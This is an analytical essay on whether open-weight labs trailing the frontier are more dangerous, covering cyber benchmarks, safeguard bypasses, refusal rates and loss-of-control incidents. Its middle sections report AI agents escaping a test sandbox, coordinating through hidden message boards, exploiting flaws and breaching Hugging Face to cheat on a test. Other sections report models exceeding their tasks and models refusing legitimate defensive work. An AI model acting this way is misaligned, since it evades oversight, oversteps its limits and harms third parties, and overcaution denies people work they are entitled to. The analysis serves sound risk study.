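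Epoch's later estimate, from 16 October, is at the top of this range. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Anthropic researchers had already reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, within five months of Claude Mythos Preview becoming the first model to do so. A model can therefore trail by less on one important skill than on an index of many skills.

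### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The model's score is the share of these milestones it reaches. In the table, "full exploit" means arbitrary code execution.

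| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the American models. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have got the results in the last column. The gap in what the public can do with the models is therefore smaller than the gap in capability shown in the table.

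Step 17 of 32 is just past the midpoint, but the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. According to TechInformed, the early steps involve scouting the network and breaking into websites, while later ones include taking apart unfamiliar software and tampering with the system that builds the company's programs.

The one complete attack shows that, once given a foothold, Kimi K3 can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network on its own. The simulation contained a deliberate route to the target, had no defenders, and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The joint assessment was also preliminary. Moonshot was still hosting the model, which limited the tests the two institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

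An outside test by the security company Irregular had similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 carried out multi-step attacks more reliably than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes on FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra later solved 63% of that set's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

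### Measuring the lag from one event

The Last Ones also provides a simpler estimate of the lag that does not depend on an index. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, a lag of about three months. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, but the public model GPT-5.5 also came out in April and could complete the attack, so the lag behind public models is about the same.

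The three-month lag is based only on whether a model ever succeeded. Mythos Preview first completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts, the difference between Kimi K3's one success and Mythos Preview's original three could be chance, but the best American models were probably much more reliable than Kimi K3 by July. A lag measured by reliability would be longer than three months.

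By December, closed models had moved well beyond The Last Ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). These tests also had safeguards off and no defenders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)).

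A week later, the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks, including Zero Energy. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*), but neither model ever completed Zero Energy.

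In December, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about as many months as they had in July, but the best closed models could reliably break into a network that no tested open-weight model had broken into. Nobody can calculate the lag behind the two Astra models until an open-weight model matches them.

### Why an estimate may be wrong

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by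 doing so. He offers this as an impression, but CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 makes it plausible.

Even without deliberate tuning, a fixed test becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra at 100% on ExploitBench, but at 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI used its own setup, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Kimi K3's 32.2%. Open-weight models can now close the gap on the original test without getting closer to Astra on new flaws.

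Testers can also overstate the lag by failing to get the best out of an open-weight model. When CAISI left out a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10%. UK AISI did not optimise its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, despite their different prices. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek would cost as much as one with Opus. However, repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and V4-Pro stalled early.

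The real lag is longer than the published one because labs have closed models they haven't released. Raschka and Epoch both compare open-weight models only with closed models that outsiders can use or test. If a lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open-weight developer that matches the model two months after release is five months behind the lab.

The gap also varies widely between skills, which is why Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, criticises treating it as a single distance. In November 2025, for instance, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking nearly equalled GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) but solved only 40% of a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 73.5%. Mozilla reports a similar spread for Kimi K3, based mostly on developers' own tests. Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites and scored 88.3 to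 GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on command-line work. On professional tasks such as reports and analysis, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable would be expected to win about 63% of direct comparisons.

### Why ability matters more than the lag

Whether someone can use a model for a particular harm depends on what that model can do, not on how much better another model is. Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably break into a small, badly protected network, and its successful attacks in UK AISI's tests cost about $42 each, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is much more capable, but that doesn't make K3.1 Pro any less useful for breaking into such a network. Equally, if even the best models can't yet carry out some attack, an open-weight model only a week behind them can't either.

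On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 had fairly similar lags at release (130 and 95 days), but their abilities were very different. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The frontier and open-weight models both advanced a long way in the 18 months between the two releases.

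The lag still helps predict when an ability will become available to anyone who downloads a model. UK AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match the Astra models' attack on Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

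## Misuse: are labs behind the frontier more dangerous?

The argument that trailing labs are more dangerous is mainly about misuse, and it has four premises:

- The trailing lab's model is able enough to help an attacker.
- Its safeguards are weaker than those of the leading models.
- Nobody can enforce or repair those safeguards once people have downloaded the weights.
- The attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere.

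All four have to be true of the same kind of attack. A model that can break into a badly protected company network may be no help in making a biological weapon.

### Ability, availability and safeguards

For a particular kind of attack, the expected number of successes with a model is

$$R = A \times N \times S$$

where $A$ is ability (the probability that the model completes the attack when it tries), $N$ is availability (the number of attempts attackers can make with it), and $S$ is the share of attempts that get past its safeguards. This table uses invented figures to show how the three combine.

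| Model | Ability | Attempts | Share past safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, closed | 60% | 500 | 2% | 6 |
| Trailing, closed | 20% | 800 | 30% | 48 |
| Trailing, open-weight | 20% | 1,000 | 90% | 180 |
| Leading, open-weight | 60% | 1,000 | 90% | 540 |

The trailing open-weight model is a third as capable as the leading closed one, but attackers succeed with it 30 times as often. If it couldn't carry out the attack at all, attackers would never succeed with it, however willing it was to help. So far, only the leading models are capable enough to pose a risk of the hardest attacks, such as breaking into UK AISI's Zero Energy network.

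Misuse is also more likely to succeed when people can keep trying. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A closed provider may ban that person after a few tries, but someone who has downloaded the model can continue.

Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 give real figures for part of the formula. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues, who published the tests, also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated misuse attempts with simple techniques. If attackers made equal numbers of attempts on both models and got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% of the time, Mythos Preview would have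 to let through 57% of requests to be as useful to them. A closed model four times as able as Mythos Preview would have to let through about 14%. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. This is only a rough comparison, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and the exploit and bypass rates come from different tests.

### Whether trailing models are able enough

In mid-2026, the best open-weight models could help with parts of a cyberattack but rarely finished one. Irregular's CyScenarioBench test requires a model to carry an attack through several dependent stages. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges, though it often managed the scouting or an early break-in before failing to build on it.

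Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model, but had seen closed models make the same progress, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

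Some tests probably overstate what GLM-5.3 can do. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 found the answer partly by remembering code from its training. An attacker looking for a new flaw in private software wouldn't get that help.

However, memory can't explain everything. According to Vonk, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was an expert, and a beginner might not have known where to direct the model or how to judge its progress. But GLM-5.3 is capable enough to help attackers who have some skill.

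There is less evidence about biology. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A model's success on biological tasks doesn't show that an untrained person could follow its advice in a laboratory.

The main objection to counting ability as danger is that defenders can use the same abilities. Z.ai argued at GLM-5.3's launch that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen report. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem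 Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Papadatos's argument is stronger when organisations are slow to install updates. Delangue's applies to large software companies, which can fix a flaw once for all their users. But those companies don't necessarily need open weights. Anthropic's selected partners used the closed Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Open weights do more for defenders who weren't selected.

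### How often the models refuse

In SaferAI's evaluation, which the press reported in August 2026, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

CAISI came to a more mixed conclusion about GLM-5.2. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and used whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench.

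Most of the difference probably comes from how the requests were worded. CAISI's 30 requests stated a bad purpose, while an exploit-building task looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security tester. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so SaferAI's result is the better guide to what a moderately careful attacker would get, although it also shows how much legitimate work Opus 4.7 refuses.

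GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the models answered and how fully, but didn't check whether the answers were right. So a confident wrong answer would count against a model even though it might hinder an attacker.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 attempted exploits and network attacks even while Moonshot was hosting it and could have added filters. GLM-5.3 wasn't much stricter than its predecessor and refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

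Attackers can also get past the safeguards of closed models, which is a serious objection to treating those models as safe. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose a universal jailbreak raises the share of requests that get past the leading closed model in the invented table from 2% to 80%. Attackers would then succeed 240 times, more than with the trailing open-weight model. This would last only until the provider noticed and blocked the jailbreak, so how quickly a provider finds jailbreaks matters as much as its usual refusal rate.

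The evidence suggests that the Chinese open-weight models these groups tested have weaker safeguards than Claude. It is much less clear that every leading lab has better safeguards than these models. Far.ai's findings concern two large American companies, and nobody has run all these models through the same set of jailbreaks.

### What survives a download

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts the temporary delay with permanent rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require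 organisations to register before using the two companies' most capable models for exploit work.

Removing a model's refusal training is cheap. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, more than the few hundred dollars Toh and Jain give for open-weight models generally. The resulting model will never refuse again, and only one person has to pay, because they can give copies to everyone else.

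CAISI treats its results as a lower bound because it tested only what prompts could achieve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure the effect of removing an open-weight model's safeguards, by comparing its dangerous abilities before and after. That difference is more useful than a refusal rate for deciding whether to publish weights.

The cost of running a very large model privately limits its availability. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at 8 bits each and fit on eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Running it would cost $16 an hour at $2 per processor, the price DeepSeek assumed in its R1 paper. A model of several terabytes would need dozens of processors and might cost $80 an hour or more, which would deter casual users but not a ransomware gang.

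If the cost of hosting cut the open-weight model's attempts in the invented table from 1,000 to 100, attackers would succeed 18 times, still three times as many as with the leading closed model but fewer than with the trailing closed one. Attackers can also rent access from a company that hosts open-weight models. The company could monitor and ban customers, but it doesn't have to adopt the original developer's rules, and attackers can look for one that hasn't adopted them.

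The premise about enforcement is the strongest of the four, since nobody can recall a published model.

### Whether attackers have better options

A criminal who can choose may prefer the strongest closed model. Anthropic has documented that criminals used Claude for extortion and that a state-linked spying campaign used it to run much of its hacking. These cases show that some attackers accept the risk of being watched to get a better model. If most do, open-weight models behind the frontier add less harm than their refusal rates suggest.

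But Anthropic found those attackers because it could see what they were doing with Claude. No provider can see what people do with downloaded weights, so a count of known incidents will make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks private use is what makes GLM-5.2 valuable to criminals. He argues that organised cybercrime involves breaking in, staying hidden and spreading through many victims' networks, and rarely depends on one difficult task. A private agent of moderate ability could help with all of this, and a gang could run teams of such agents without a provider reading the requests. This is an opinion about how criminals will behave, and Saxe gives no figures on which models they choose. Irregular's results also partly count against his prediction, because GLM-5.2 was weakest at carrying an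 attack through from one stage to the next, though the prediction fits GLM-5.3 better.

The answer depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one exploit quickly may do best with a stolen account on a closed service. A group that plans to run agents for months is better served by a model that no provider can shut off, even if it is somewhat less capable. If several open-weight models of similar ability are already public, another release gives either attacker little that is new.

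### Safety frameworks and grades

Published safety frameworks and risk assessments also give some evidence of whether trailing labs take less care. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did co-write a general framework with Concordia AI, and it is stricter with open-weight models than with closed ones. The Chinese technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses models for cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. Only the first two are mainly about misuse, and biological weapons are not on the list.

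Neither the US nor the Chinese government has filled this gap. The White House's voluntary framework covers the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open-weight ones. Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

The table compares two recent assessments. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores models on tests of four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices in six areas. Higher scores and grades are better.

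| Developer | Systemic-risk score, September 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | C |
| xAI | 59.6 | failed |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | passed |
| Google | 50.9 | C |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | passed |
| Meta | 33.9 | passed |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | failed |
| Mistral | 17.9 | failed |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first on both the risk tests and the index, and DeepSeek and Mistral come last, which fits the claim that trailing labs have weaker safeguards. The labs in the middle don't fit it. Z.ai scores higher than Google on the risk tests and level with xAI, and it passed the index while xAI failed. As with CAISI's 30 requests, Z.ai's good score may overstate its safeguards, because the dashboard's cyber test uses explicit requests for offensive help. GLM models are better at refusing those than at refusing technical tasks that amount to an attack.

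These grades describe models and companies as they stand, and don't measure how a model behaves after someone retrains it. Leading labs can also abandon good practices. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

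### Trailing labs that keep their weights closed

Much of the argument about trailing labs is really about open weights, because most of the best-known trailing developers currently publish their weights. Lower capability reduces the risk by lowering the ability term in the formula, but publishing the weights increases it by raising the other two terms, whichever lab does it. In the invented table, the leading model with open weights is by far the most dangerous.

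Mistral did badly in both gradings, which predate its Large 4 model. If Large 4 refuses as little as those grades suggest, attackers could get a good deal of help from it. But because Large 4 is closed, Mistral can monitor attackers, ban them and improve its filters quickly. It already makes a suitable filter, Shieldstral, which screens text and images against written rules. If Mistral ran Shieldstral on its own servers, customers could not switch it off.

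A closed trailing lab can therefore be more dangerous than a leading one if it neglects these protections, as the table illustrates (48 successes against 6). A small lab may have less money for monitoring and less experience with determined attackers, but it can fix these weaknesses, and its model's lower ability limits the damage in the meantime. There is no good reason to think that being behind in itself makes a lab more dangerous.

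### Whether early harms would prompt a response in time

Scott Alexander is neutral on whether governments should restrict open weights, but in *Open Questions On Open Weights* he argues that they can wait until misuse does visible harm, because people resist efforts to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one begins. He expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking and cause perhaps billions of dollars in damage, after which governments would panic and ban such models. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would fail and use up political goodwill, so he would save that effort for dangers that give no warning.

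This argument is fairly persuasive for hacking. Attacks are frequent, victims notice many of them, and the damage would probably grow over many incidents. Its weak point is attribution, because a downloaded model leaves no records with a provider. Investigators might know that a hospital had lost its data without knowing that the attackers had used an open-weight model. Governments would then have a reason to spend on security but not an obvious reason to restrict models.

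Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. He writes that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will act. But the median is a poor guide to the danger, which comes from the rare attack that kills a great many people. A median of zero also weakens the warning he is counting on, because doubling the effectiveness of an attack that would have killed nobody still results in no deaths.

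He gives the strongest counterargument himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings. If each takes four months, the interval lasts three years. If visible AI-assisted attacks come at random about once every two years, there is a 22% chance that none occurs in that time. With two-month doublings, the chance rises to 47%. These rates are guesses, but the chance of no warning is uncomfortably high with either doubling time.

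Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. More frequent attacks would shorten the wait. But alarm about hacking might not help with biology, because a government could restrict models that are good at cyberattacks without restricting a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

His argument also depends on ability rising in small steps. On a set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, according to Vonk, while GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM therefore went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding in a single version. A ban after the first serious attack would stop later releases without recalling earlier ones, so attackers would keep the best model already published. Waiting for such an attack is safe only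 if that model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

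## Loss of control: are the leading labs more dangerous?

When people misuse a model, they supply the intention and often much of the skill, so even a mediocre model can help them do damage. In loss of control, nobody directs the harm, and the model has to get past its developer's defences and carry out a plan by itself. Only a very capable model could do great harm this way, and the leading labs build the most capable models first. On this argument, the leading labs create most of the risk, while trailing labs are safe because their models aren't capable enough, however badly they align them (train them to act as intended).

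### Safety through limited ability

Anthropic defends its own models partly on the grounds that their capabilities are limited. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

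Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

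If the leading labs' models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the weaker models of trailing labs should be even safer. But this protection disappears as models improve, and it may be hard to tell when. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its analysis, that covert abilities might be stronger than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

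### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models were trying to cheat on a test.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated environments without direct internet access) and installed software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off its usual cyber filters and reduced the models' refusals. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

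The warning signs began two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent whose task required files it couldn't reach tried to break into Artifactory and incidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent wrote a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

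On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Other agents had already gained administrator control of Artifactory, and their heavy use made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI removed the compromised system, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response still did not understand why the messages mattered.

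The next day the agents built a new message board out of folder names and exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get back online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

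Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its security team had first asked a leading American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". TechNode (2026) reports that the team then finished the analysis using Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

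Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. It connected the activity to the breach the next day and informed Hugging Face. In a later update to its public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

The breach fits the incapacity argument, because the agents had to discover unknown flaws in real systems and combine them. Few models could do that in July, when Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's much easier simulated attack only once in ten attempts. But OpenAI's mistakes also contributed. It had given many of the agents the same Artifactory credentials, and its staff let the tests continue after an alert. A trailing lab with an equally able model could make the same mistakes. OpenAI says the guardrails it runs around its released models would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but downloaded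 weights don't come with such guardrails.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would read the records of an attack without refusing. This shows that a weaker model can help defenders against stronger ones, at least in working out what happened. It is not evidence that GLM-5.2's developer is safer than OpenAI, because the same willingness helps criminals. Open weights were the quicker way to get help in an emergency, but OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, so they are not the only way.

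### More incidents, or more disclosure?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. An outside partner had built the tests and accidentally connected them to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. It had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but it later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

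In a separate test by UK AISI, with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

The number of known incidents depends heavily on how thoroughly a lab searches for them. Anthropic found three of its four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A lab that had the same four incidents but never ran such a search could honestly report none.

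Outside scrutiny is uneven too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of agents going rogue inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developers did. The leaders' longer list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that their models misbehave more often, but better evidence that their models can do damage when they misbehave, because a failed attempt to break into a company may leave nothing to report.

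Open weights would allow a fairer comparison. Testers could give Kimi K3.1 Pro the tasks UK AISI gave Mythos 5, replacing the internet with a convincing imitation, and count how often each model went beyond its task. This would measure the models' tendencies, but only Moonshot's records could show any incidents during its own training and testing.

### When the followers catch up

Being behind protects a lab only until its models become capable enough to be dangerous, which has already happened for some kinds of incident. In December, UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which strayed in 9 of 43 runs. Nobody has shown that K3.1 Pro would stray as often, but Moonshot can no longer rely on its model being too weak to do similar damage.

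At that point the safety of a trailing lab depends on its alignment work and monitoring. The grades and refusal tests discussed under misuse suggest that several trailing labs do less to prevent misuse, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would act against its developer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring that, and that training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests. The claim that trailing labs' models are worse aligned is therefore plausible but largely untested.

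It is easier to show that a follower's open-weight model would be harder to contain. OpenAI could shut down its prototype, but nobody could shut down every copy of K3.1 Pro. Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who download a model can use it but can't improve it as a frontier lab would, because they lack the computing power. This limits a runaway process in which AI builds ever stronger AI, but it doesn't stop a badly supervised agent from breaking into other people's computers.

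Close competitors also affect how the leading labs behave. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public learns less about a leading lab's risks when rivals are close behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, weighed the same concern before publishing figures on his company's progress, and decided that shared safety measures were more urgent (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

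### Do cautious labs move more slowly?

According to a common argument about competition, cautious labs accept extra tests and delays while reckless ones press ahead. The reckless labs then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research, so their lead grows. Without rules that bind everyone, the most dangerous labs would end up leading.

Caution clearly slows labs down and costs them money. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its September pause in training and testing its strongest models came "at a real competitive cost". Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists costly choices such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.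 Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations partly forced several of them.

But a lab can lose weeks on one model and still advance faster than its rivals. Anthropic came first in both safety gradings described earlier, and it is also one of the leaders in capability, with deals for $500 billion of computing power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that caution even brings advantages. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that competitors then took an interest in them. Money, chips and talent probably affect a lab's speed more than the length of its safety tests does.

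Anthropic is an imperfect example because it has given up some of the most demanding forms of caution. The latest version of its safety policy drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't show that risks are under control, which may be partly why it has stayed at the front. Amodei admits that a company at the front has more influence on others but "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what is needed.

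The argument about reckless labs is therefore weakest when applied to today's leaders, because they include the best-graded lab. It would be much stronger if a cautious lab had to stop for many months, because rivals could then overtake it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

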